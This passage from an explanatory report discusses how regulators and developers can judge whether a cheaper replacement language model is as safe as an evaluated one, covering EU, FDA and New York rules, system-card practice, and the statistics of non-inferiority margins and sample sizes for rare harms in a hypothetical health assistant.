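Some regulators already accept arguments of this kind. Littlewood and colleagues cite the American rule that lets a medical device onto the market if it is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, and a French requirement that a changed railway system be at least as safe as before. For AI, the most detailed version is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can sign this code to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

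The chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk that arises from the most advanced capabilities and could have large effects across the EU. Signatories must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They assess each model separately for each risk, so a replacement may qualify for lighter treatment on one risk but not another.

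The developer first needs a "safe reference model", which would normally be the evaluated model. This model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have passed the full assessment, with a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about how the model works and behaves, which the Code presumes for the developer's own models. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

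The replacement counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets all of these conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the replacement could cause the harm.
2. On relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, all of the replacement's scores are lower than the reference model's or equal to them "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a small increase in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
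3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, available tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything the exemption allowed it to skip.

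| Duty under the Code | Treatment of a "similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | No longer applies for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | No longer applies for that risk |
| Update the report on a leading model at least every six months | No longer applies if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
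| Publish a summary of the report where this is needed to assess or reduce risk | No longer applies |
| Assess the risks and report to the AI Office before release | Still applies, and the report must justify the comparison |
| Report serious incidents | Still applies |

The exemption therefore removes much of the outside scrutiny, but the developer is still responsible for its own assessment. The Code separately allows developers not to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

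Comparing benchmark scores makes sense for harms that require a skilled model. If the evaluated model couldn't help someone build a weapon, a replacement with lower scores in biology and chemistry probably can't either. For missed emergencies, a lower score suggests more risk. The Code lists public health among its types of risk and unreliable performance among the possible sources, but it defines systemic risk as linked to advanced capabilities, which poorly fits a model that misses heart attacks because it is less capable.

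The rule covers changed refusals more easily, because a developer has to consider differences in safeguards and tendencies. The word "known" is a weak point, since a developer who has never tested a distilled model's refusals may know of no difference. An overseer could reply that published experiments, such as Zhang and colleagues', give reasonable grounds to expect one. The Code doesn't specify how much evidence about other companies' models is enough.

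A quantized copy may fall under another rule, because the Code treats versions of a model as part of the same model. If a change materially alters the model's capabilities or tendencies and undermines the case for its safety, the developer must update the assessment before offering the changed version. The developer would still have to test the quantized copy to learn whether the change was material.

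### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including those that contain AI. A manufacturer can ask it to approve certain future changes along with the device by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA approves, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (Foley, *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*), and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*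 (2025).

If the health assistant were a regulated device, its developer might plan to quantize the model to 8 bits, run a fixed set of emergency conversations on that exact copy, and keep the old model if the number of missed emergencies rose by more than a stated amount. The developer would choose the tests and the passing mark before seeing any results and would have to defend them to the regulator. That is an advantage over the European rule, which lets the developer build the model first, then make the comparison and report it.

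A plan can't cover a replacement that nobody foresaw, such as a new model bought from another company because its price has fallen. Advance approval also doesn't make a test of 10,000 conversations better at detecting a rare harm.

### Distilled models under New York law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered distilled models explicitly. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the law the governor signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations at a cost of over $100 million. The definition also included smaller models distilled from such a model, so a developer would have been subject to the law even if it released only the distilled model.

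The final version drops this provision. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act removed both the reference to distillation and the $100 million threshold, leaving the amount of training computation as the test. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The heaviest duties now fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, where the earlier test used spending on computation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* also notes.

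So the act no longer covers a replacement model just because it was distilled. A student trained separately with less than 10²⁶ operations would probably fall outside the definition, however much it had learned from a frontier model. A quantized copy is a harder case, because its weights come from training that exceeded the threshold. The legal consequences of distillation and quantization may differ, but a user can't infer from either method how safe the resulting model is.

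### What developers retest

Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, shows how a developer can combine new tests with earlier work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* first covered the whole family, with safeguards adapted to each model's capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna to replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. Its *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes these versions. The July versions remained in use in the programming tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. Two different models named GPT-5.6 Luna were therefore in use at once, and anyone relying on "Luna's safety results" had to know whether they came from the July or August version.

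OpenAI ran new safety evaluations on the August models, including tests for disallowed content and for conversations about mental health. For the first time, it also published dedicated tests of behaviour with users under 18. It classified both August models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and then carried over the safeguards from the earlier card. Reusing safeguards is reasonable, but the August models may word their answers differently, so a filter that worked on the July model's answers may work less well on theirs.

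OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the PDF edition of the card, also explains that the company tested safety behaviour at the lowest reasoning setting it offers users, because most use is at that setting, and tested capabilities at the highest. This fits the difference between harms from mistakes and harms that need skill. A model is more likely to overlook a symptom when it answers quickly, and its ability to help an attacker is best judged when it has time to work. Safety results from a slower, more expensive setting would be of little help to the health assistant's developer, whose users get the fast one.

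OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with more parallel computation. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could materially change the risk. The case for reusing results is fairly strong here because the weights are identical and the company could name what differed. A distilled replacement has new weights, so the same reasoning would justify much less reuse.

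Claude Sonnet 5 is a useful comparison because Anthropic also sells more capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 says the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, but Anthropic still tested the model's risk in several areas under its safety policy. It judged the risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. A developer that had reused the results for an older Sonnet instead would have missed that increase.

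Earlier results can also change after publication. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the system card of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The same day, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because of a mistake in the test's configuration. It had also updated some of its alignment tests, so the appendix gave Astra's results on the new versions. Rerunning the evaluated model is sensible because a difference between an old score and a new one might otherwise come from the test rather than the models.

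### Where a lighter evaluation makes sense

Full evaluations are slow. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most methods of testing systemic risks, and free ChatGPT users got a new default model about every two or three months during 2026. If every cheaper model needed a full evaluation, developers would release fewer of them, and some people would keep using an older model that might be less safe. Spending a month confirming that a small model can't design a weapon also leaves experts less time to test models that might be able to.

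Lower capability justifies some of this saving, but a lower price can weaken that justification. At one twenty-fifth of the price, an attacker can buy 25 answers from the replacement for the price of one from the evaluated model. Suppose the evaluated model's answer works 5% of the time and the replacement's only 1%. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell which one worked, as is often possible with computer code, 25 answers from the replacement give a 22% chance that at least one works. The Code partly addresses this by listing a model's reach among the things that can increase risk. A cheaper service may also have many more ordinary users, so the same harm rate would injure more people, even if the service also helped more.

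There is little reason to skip tests for mistakes and refusals, because a cheaper model can do worse on both. These tests needn't involve outside weapons experts or take months. Running the same emergency conversations and harmful requests through both models costs little compared with the savings from the switch, although clinicians may have to check the answers.

How much of the earlier evaluation the developer can reuse also depends on how the replacement was made cheaper. If the developer only rewrote the programs that do the arithmetic, nearly all the earlier results should still apply, provided a check shows that the outputs match. For a quantized copy, the old limits on dangerous capabilities are probably still informative, but refusals and emergency advice need new tests. For a distilled model, the developer should also look for new behaviors and for worse performance in particular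 languages. For a model from another company, the developer may not know enough to use the earlier results at all.

Some of the information in the file doesn't depend on the model, and it still counts as long as the users stay the same. For the health assistant, this "model-independent information", as the Code calls it, includes how often users describe emergencies, how they word them, and which bad advice has injured people. The test conversations can also be reused, including those the evaluated model handled correctly, because the replacement may fail on different ones.

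## Stating the safety claim and the margin

The developer of the health assistant has decided to retest emergency advice and refusals. Before running the tests, it should write down what it wants them to show. "The replacement is as safe as the evaluated model" is too vague, because people use it to make at least four different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

### Four claims

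A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, which the tester keeps unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. The *alternative hypothesis* is the claim the tester hopes to establish. For safety, the null hypothesis should be that the replacement is unacceptable, so that the developer has to supply evidence that it is acceptable. In the table, *E* is the evaluated model's harm rate, *R* is the replacement's, *C* is a fixed ceiling and *M* is the margin.

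| Claim | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: the replacement's harm rate is below a fixed level | *R* ≥ *C* | *R* < *C* |
| Superiority: the replacement is safer | *R* ≥ *E* | *R* < *E* |
| Non-inferiority: the replacement is worse by less than the margin, if at all | *R* ≥ *E* + *M* | *R* < *E* + *M* |
| Equivalence: the two rates differ by less than the margin in either direction | *R* ≤ *E* − *M* or *R* ≥ *E* + *M* | *E* − *M* < *R* < *E* + *M* |

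Confidence intervals show which of these claims the data support. For a ceiling, the upper end of the interval for *R* must lie below *C*. The other claims depend on the interval for the difference, *R* − *E*. Its upper end must lie below zero for superiority and below *M* for non-inferiority. For equivalence, the whole interval must lie between −*M* and *M*. With an ordinary 95% interval, a replacement that is just bad enough to be unacceptable has about a 2.5% chance of passing.

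The name "non-inferiority" is misleading. The FDA's guidance for drug makers, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), describes a hypothetical trial in which the whole confidence interval for the difference between the drugs lies between zero and the margin. The new drug is then demonstrably worse than the old one, but it still counts as non-inferior because the difference is smaller than the margin. A developer who calls a replacement model non-inferior should therefore also publish the estimated difference.

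A ceiling on harm doesn't compare the replacement with the evaluated model, so a replacement could be ten times as harmful and still meet a generous ceiling. A replacement that is non-inferior to a dangerous model may be just as dangerous. Equivalence makes sense for refusals, where a change in either direction can hurt people, but requiring it for severe harm would mean rejecting a replacement for being much safer.

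*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) adapts superiority and non-inferiority tests to machine-learning models, and mentions lower cost as a reason to accept a model that is merely not much worse. It also shows that intervals are too narrow when the tester treats related test items as independent. For example, ten versions of one stroke conversation give the developer less evidence than ten conversations about unrelated emergencies.

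### Why finding no difference is not enough

A difference between two models is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would have a low probability, usually below 5%, if the models were equally safe. A test may find no significant difference because the models are similar or because the test was too small. Developers often conclude from such a result that the models are equally safe. But if the evaluated model causes severe harm once in 100,000 conversations, a replacement ten times as harmful would still have a 37% chance of causing none in 10,000 test conversations.

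The lack of a significant difference therefore does not establish any of the four claims. Both models could be above the ceiling, and an interval that includes zero may extend past the margin on either side.

Patodiya (2026) gives a real example in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*. She ran 24 versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, on the same 542 tasks. The 4-bit version of the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, solved 3.3 percentage points fewer tasks than the 16-bit version. This difference was not significant after a correction for testing four model sizes. But the 90% interval for the loss ran from 0.9 to 5.7 points, and its upper end was well above Patodiya's margin of 3 points, so she did not count the 4-bit version as non-inferior.

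Treating "no significant difference" as a pass rewards poor testing, because a smaller test is less likely to find a difference. Under a non-inferiority claim, a small test leaves a wide confidence interval, so the replacement usually fails.

### How drug regulators choose a margin

The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the old drug's entire benefit over a placebo, which the manufacturer estimates cautiously from earlier trials. If the new drug is worse than the old one by less than M1, it has at least some effect. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of benefit, and it can't exceed M1.

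In one of the agency's examples, earlier trials showed that the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase reduced deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1 points, which became M1. Clinicians decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The trial of the new drug, reteplase, ruled out an increase in deaths that large, and the FDA approved it.

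Applied to the health assistant, the same rule would allow too many missed emergencies. Suppose the evaluated model recognizes 98% of emergencies, and 60% of the same people would have sought help without it. Its benefit is 38 percentage points. A replacement that kept half of this benefit would recognize 79% of emergencies and miss 21%, more than ten times as many as the evaluated model. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a treatment's large effect doesn't make it acceptable to lose a large part of that effect.

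The FDA guidance also covers only effectiveness, but the European draft covers safety too, and bases the margin on how much additional risk is clinically acceptable. The FDA once set such limits for diabetes drugs. Under a 2008 policy, manufacturers had to compare cardiovascular risk between patients taking the drug and a control group. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval and eventually below 1.3, if necessary through a trial after approval. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), another draft, withdrew the policy because none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of events such as heart attacks, and some had found a lower one. The two thresholds are still a useful precedent for allowing a product onto the market while requiring stronger evidence later.

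Choosing the margin still requires a subjective judgment about what is acceptable, so the developer should record who made it and why. In response to the FDA's draft, EFSPI (2025), a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, objected that choosing M2 was subjective and often poorly understood, and proposed requiring only M1. That would be a poor solution for the assistant, because M1 would allow a replacement barely better than no assistant.

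The agencies also differ on how much practicality should count. The FDA acknowledges that keeping half the benefit is usual in heart trials partly because a stricter margin would make the trials too large. The EMA says that if a trial of feasible size can't rule out a relevant loss, the sponsor should admit this and not invent a margin that the trial can meet. The EMA's position is safer for rare harms, because a margin loose enough to be met by 10,000 conversations without a severe harm would allow thousands of severe harms a month.

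### Percentage points and ratios

A margin of one percentage point may be reasonable for minor errors. If the evaluated model makes them in 2% of its answers, the replacement could make them in up to 3%. For severe harms, the same margin is 1,000 times the assistant's assumed rate of 1 in 100,000. With 10 million conversations a month, it would allow severe harms to rise from 100 a month to just under 100,100.

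A relative margin avoids this problem. If the evaluated model causes 100 severe harms a month and the replacement must cause them less than 1.25 times as often, the limit is 125 a month. Ratios also tend to remain more stable when the underlying rate changes, as the FDA found with clot-dissolving drugs. As general care improved and fewer heart-attack patients died, the drugs could lower the death rate by fewer percentage points, so the agency switched to relative margins. For tenecteplase, the margin was 1.14 times the death rate on the existing drug. The trial's upper confidence limit for that ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

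The ratio's stability is useful to the assistant's developer, who will probably test only on emergencies. If the evaluated model misses 2% of them and the replacement misses 2.5%, the difference is half a percentage point. In real use, where one conversation in 2,000 is an emergency, the difference is only 0.25 per 100,000 conversations. The ratio is 1.25 in both settings, provided that the test emergencies resemble the real ones and that all severe harms come from missed emergencies.

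Ratios can mislead too. Doubling a harm that occurs once in 100 million conversations would add about one case every ten months, while a 25% increase in a common serious harm could injure thousands of people. The developer also doesn't know the evaluated model's true rate, and if that rate is already too high, a 25% margin would allow an even higher one. It therefore makes sense to combine a relative margin with a ceiling on the absolute rate.

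The margin should also depend on the severity of the harm. The FDA generally expects a stricter margin when failure is irreversible. The table gives possible margins for the assistant, based on assumed rates.

| Harm | Evaluated model's rate per 100,000 | Replacement must stay below | Most additional cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor error with no effect on health | 2,000 | 3,000 (1.5 times) | 100,000 |
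| Recoverable harm, such as a week's delay in treating an infection | 50 | 70 (1.4 times) | 2,000 |
| Death or lasting injury | 1 | 1.25 (1.25 times) | 25 |

The developer should apply each limit separately, because minor errors would swamp everything else in a combined rate.

An average over all users can also hide a large increase in harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of conversations are in languages with little training text, and all users start with the same harm rate. If the replacement harms those users six times as often as before and everyone else at the same rate as before, the overall rate rises by only 25% (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25). The developer therefore needs margins for vulnerable groups as well, although smaller groups are harder to test.

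### Whether savings can justify more harm

In the example from the first section, moving from Sol to Luna saves $384,000 a month. If the move also caused 25 additional severe harms a month, the developer would save $15,360 per harm. Many people would find that indefensible, especially because the developer keeps the money while other people suffer the harm. Users who don't know about the switch can't consent to it, and the developer could avoid the additional harm by continuing to pay for the evaluated model.

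One reply is that allowing no margin would also rule out harmless replacements. Even if the new model is exactly as safe as the old one, no finite test can prove that it isn't slightly worse. The developer could demand proof that the new model is safer, but an equally safe model would nearly always fail that test. Some margin is necessary because tests are imprecise, even if nobody wants to trade safety for money. This argument justifies only as large a margin as good testing needs, and it doesn't make a known increase in harm acceptable.

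Another defence is that cheaper advice reaches more people. Suppose the savings pay for 2 million more conversations a month, including 1,000 emergencies. If the replacement recognizes 97.5% of these and 60% of the people would have sought help anyway, 375 more people get help, compared with 25 additional severe harms among existing users. On a simple count of lives, the switch is clearly better. Someone who thinks a company may not endanger its existing users to benefit others could still object, since the 25 people harmed are not among the 375 helped.

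Existing users might still accept the change if they understood it, because each conversation would carry an additional risk of 1 in 400,000 and they might benefit from free access themselves at another time. That argument fails if the risk falls mostly on people who write in Bengali while the savings benefit everyone else.

Medical regulators differ on whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider M2 when a new drug has an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The EMA accepts that a proven advantage can outweigh a modest loss in the final decision, but it does not let a sponsor widen the margin in advance for an advantage it only expects. The EMA's approach suits the assistant better. The developer should set the margin as if the replacement saved no money, then argue separately that wider access justifies any remaining increase in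 harm. For that argument to hold, the developer would need to show that the savings paid for wider access and did not just become profit. It should also tell users about the increase.

### Small losses that add up

A margin that looks reasonable for one replacement can become dangerous when developers replace models repeatedly. Suppose each new model is allowed to cause up to 1.25 times as much severe harm as its predecessor. After three replacements, the rate could reach 1.25³ ≈ 1.95 times the original, or 195 severe harms a month instead of 100, even though every replacement met its margin. Statisticians who study drug trials call this problem *biocreep*.

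The default model for free ChatGPT users changed three times between March and October 2026, so losses in safety could add up within a year. They won't necessarily add up, because some replacements will be safer than the models they replace. But a developer who always looks for the cheapest model that passes is likely to choose some that are slightly worse.

The best protection is to compare every replacement with the same fixed model. That model must remain available, which is difficult if the developer rents it from a company that later retires it. Saved answers can help, but only for the old test conversations. Alternatively, the developer can divide the total allowed increase among the replacements. To stay within 1.25 times the original rate after three replacements, each model must stay within about 1.077 times the rate of the one before it, which requires much larger tests.

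A fixed reference model can become too lenient a standard if models improve. When comparing risks, the EMA usually prefers the best available treatment as the comparator. The assistant's developer could similarly adopt a new reference model once it has good evidence that the new one is safer, and never adopt a more harmful one.

### Including a model that should fail

A test that can't detect a bad model will make every model look acceptable. Drug researchers call a trial's ability to detect a difference of a stated size *assay sensitivity*. The FDA points out that two drugs may perform alike because both work or because neither does. Trials of antidepressants and painkillers often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo, so similar results for two such drugs may not show that either one works.

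Careless work is more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial than in a superiority trial. If patients don't take their medicine or doctors record outcomes badly, the two groups' results tend to look alike. This makes it harder to show that a new drug is better, but easier to show that it is not much worse. A language-model test can go wrong in the same way if the emergencies are too obvious or the grader overlooks dangerous advice.

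Researchers can check a drug trial's sensitivity by including a placebo group, but giving a placebo to seriously ill people is often unethical. The developer of a language model can run a similar check safely, because bad answers harm nobody if only testers see them. Clinicians can take the evaluated model's answers to the test emergencies and replace enough good ones with dangerous ones to double the share of missed emergencies from 2% to 4%. The grader then judges these answers along with the others, without knowing the source of any of them. If this known-bad control meets the 1.25 margin, the developer should not trust the replacement's pass either.

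One of the files Patodiya downloaded, a 3-billion-parameter model at a nominal 3 bits, solved only 7 of 542 tasks, while the 4-bit version solved 366. Her tests detected this defect, but almost any test would detect one that large, so the result doesn't show that hers could detect a loss of 3 percentage points.

Planted errors check the grader and the analysis, but not whether the test conversations are hard enough. To check that, the developer also needs a model that makes its own mistakes, such as a copy quantized so severely that clinicians have already seen it miss subtle emergencies. The replacement may still fail in a way that neither control does.

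### Why the margin must come first

A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make any replacement pass by setting the margin just above the upper end of the interval. The FDA therefore won't accept an unplanned claim of non-inferiority after a failed superiority trial if the sponsor set the margin once the results were known. The EMA strongly discourages such margins because it is hard to prove that the data didn't influence them.

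Patodiya compared the 4-bit version of each model with the most precise version tested at that size. She states that she chose her 3-point margin after seeing the data, and her published intervals show how much the conclusion depends on that margin.

| Model size | 90% interval for the 4-bit version's loss, in percentage points | Non-inferior at 2 points | Non-inferior at 3 points | Non-inferior at 6 points |
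|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.9 to 5.7 | No | No | Yes |
| 1.5 billion | −2.6 to 2.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 billion | −3.1 to 0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 billion | −1.1 to 2.6 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only one of the four models passes with a margin of 2 points, while all four pass with a margin of 6. Patodiya's main advice, to start with the 4-bit version for every model of at least 1.5 billion parameters, depends partly on the 3-point margin. She defended that margin by noting that it is less than 5.2 points, the smallest gain from moving from the 3-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion one. That is a sensible reason for a margin below 5.2, but it would have justified 2 or 4 equally well. She also reported that every verdict, including those on equivalence, stays the same for margins between 2.6 and 3.1 points, which is a narrow range.

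Her disclosure is valuable because readers can apply a different margin to the intervals. Other developers who forgot to set a margin should also say so, and publish the interval without claiming non-inferiority. The choice between a margin of 2 points and 3 matters little to an occasional user of a programming assistant, but a similar choice for a health assistant could determine whether a model that injures people goes into service.

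### The claim for the health assistant

The developer writes the following claim, dates it and gives it to an overseer before testing begins:

> We will test the exact 4-bit copy that users would receive, with the same instructions, safeguards and reasoning setting. We expect users, languages and questions to resemble those of the past three months. Under these conditions, we claim that the replacement gives advice that would probably cause death or lasting injury, if followed, less than 1.25 times as often as the evaluated model, and in fewer than 2 in 100,000 conversations. We also claim that it causes recoverable harm less than 1.4 times as often, makes minor errors less than 1.5 times as often and, in each supported language, misses less than 1.5 times as many emergencies. We will accept each part of the claim only if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below the stated limit.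 We will disregard a pass if a control that misses twice as many emergencies also passes. Clinicians and patient representatives who do not benefit from the savings chose these limits, and we attach their reasons. We will not change the limits after seeing results. If we cannot establish every part, we will keep the evaluated model in general service and report which parts remain unproven. We will compare later replacements with the same evaluated model until we have established that another model is safer.

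The ceiling of 2 in 100,000 matters because the evaluated model may be more harmful than the developer thinks. If its true rate of severe harm were 4 in 100,000, a replacement could meet the relative margin and still cause nearly 500 severe harms a month. Because a replacement has to pass every part of the safety claim, testing several parts doesn't raise the chance of approving an unacceptable replacement, but it does raise the chance of rejecting an acceptable one.

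## Calculating how many tests a rare harm needs

Testing either of the developer's limits on severe harm, the ceiling of 2 in 100,000 or the relative margin of 1.25, requires many more conversations than the 10,000 considered so far. The ceiling is easier to test because it involves only one model.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the replacement causes harm in a share *p* of conversations. A single conversation then passes without harm with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent conversations all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a test would come out clean only 5% of the time:

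(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand called this the *rule of three* in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 patients, it gives 15% (Eypasch, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995), and the exact answer is 14%.

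Eypasch wanted surgeons to use the rule because many were reporting perfect records. He applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

For the health assistant, the rule gives the earlier limit of 30 in 100,000 after 10,000 clean conversations. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean conversations. Meeting the ceiling of 2 in 100,000 takes 150,000, or about 184,000 with the two-sided 95% interval that the developer promised. The two-sided interval needs more because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end.

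Even a good model can fail such a test. With 300,000 conversations, a model whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 passes 5% of the time, as intended. But a model ten times safer passes only about 74% of the time, because a single harm is enough to fail it. The developer can allow a few harms by running a longer test. Each row of the table keeps the upper limit on the harm rate at 1 in 100,000.

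| Harms allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 1.05 million | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 1.70 million | 77% | over 99% |

The developer has to choose a row before the test starts. If they see a harm and then keep adding conversations until the total looks acceptable, a bad model gets several chances to pass.

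Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example also involved a replacement. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent had reacted. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, objected that this calculation ignores what people already know. They began by assuming that the new agent's expected risk equalled the old one's, with a 95% chance that its actual risk was less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, the new agent's expected risk fell to 0.022%, about one seventh of the old agent's.

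An agent exactly as risky as the old one would produce this result 78% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for such a large improvement. The estimated improvement comes mostly from the shape of the starting belief, which gave about a two in three chance that the new agent's risk was below one in a million. Winkler and colleagues are right that an upper limit is a poor best estimate, but they also show that several supposedly neutral starting beliefs lead to very different estimates when nobody has yet seen a harm. An overseer should therefore ask for the upper limit as well as any estimate that depends on a starting belief.

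### Comparing two models

Detecting a difference between two models takes more conversations, because chance affects both counts. The standard formula for the number needed from each model is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two harm rates, *z*₁ depends on the false-alarm rate the developer accepts, and *z*₂ depends on the power. For a 5% one-sided false-alarm rate and 80% power, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 0.842, so the first factor is about 6.18. If the rates are 1 and 2 in 100,000, the bracket is about 3 in 100,000 and the squared difference is 1 in 10 billion, so the developer needs about 1.9 million conversations with each model.

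In a test of that size, the developer should expect about 19 severe harms from the evaluated model and 37 from the replacement. Detecting a doubling in the rate of any rare harm would take nearly the same counts, so the size of the test depends mainly on how many prompts it takes to produce them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model. The assistant's rates are 500 times lower, so its test is about 500 times larger.

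For a non-inferiority claim, the developer replaces *p*₁ − *p*₂ with the distance between the margin and the true difference. If the models are equally safe and the margin is 1 in 100,000, the test needs about 1.2 million conversations per model. The table shows how much the number of conversations depends on the claim, again with 80% power.

| What the developer wants to show | True rates per 100,000 (evaluated, replacement) | One-sided error rate | Conversations per model |
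|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has doubled | 1 and 2 | 5% | 1.9 million |
| The increase is below 1 in 100,000 | 1 and 1 | 5% | 1.2 million |
| The increase is below 1 in 100,000 | 1 and 1 | 2.5% | 1.6 million |
| The increase is below 1 in 100,000 | 1 and 1.5 | 5% | 6.2 million |
| The replacement is less than 1.25 times as harmful | 1 and 1 | 2.5% | 32 million |

All of these figures are approximate, particularly where the developer would expect only a dozen or so harms from each model. The last row is the claim the developer wrote down. Testing it takes 32 million conversations for each model, which is more than three months of the assistant's traffic. It takes so many because the claim allows an increase of only 0.25 in 100,000, and because the developer must estimate the evaluated model's rate from the same test.

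The developer therefore can't establish this claim by sampling ordinary conversations. Testing only on emergencies requires far fewer conversations. If the evaluated model misses 2% of emergencies, testing for the same relative margin takes about 16,000 of them per model, provided that they resemble real ones and that severe harms rarely arise in other conversations. More elaborate methods can also reduce the number of samples. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare harmful outputs.

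Running 1.9 million conversations on each of Sol and Luna would cost roughly $77,000, which the switch would save in about six days. But if a clinician needs two minutes to read each conversation, reading them all would take about 124,000 hours, or a year's work for about 60 clinicians. A test of this size is practical only if a program does most of the grading.

### How far a clean result should change an opinion

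A smaller test may still deserve some weight, even if it can't establish the claim. Kaur measures this weight with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For a test of *n* prompts without harm, the ratio is

[(1 − *p*(dangerous)) / (1 − *p*(acceptable))]ⁿ.

An overseer multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result provides no evidence.

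Kaur works through a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000 and an acceptable one 1 time in 2,000. A test with no harmful answers then has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, dangerous to acceptable. An overseer who began with even odds would still see a 44% chance that the model was dangerous. Exactly one harmful answer would have a ratio of 1.54 and raise the chance from 50% to 61%, so it would be stronger evidence than a test with none.

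For more common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed harm. With 520 prompts, and a dangerous model twice as harmful as an acceptable one, this is true when the dangerous model's rate of harm is above 1.33 in 1,000. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless, and the argument is convincing for common harms.

But the comparison becomes misleading at higher rates. Above about 2.7 in 1,000, finding one harm in 520 prompts also favours the acceptable model, because the dangerous one should have produced more. In Kaur's example, where the rate is 1%, finding no harms gives 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one, but both results are evidence of safety.

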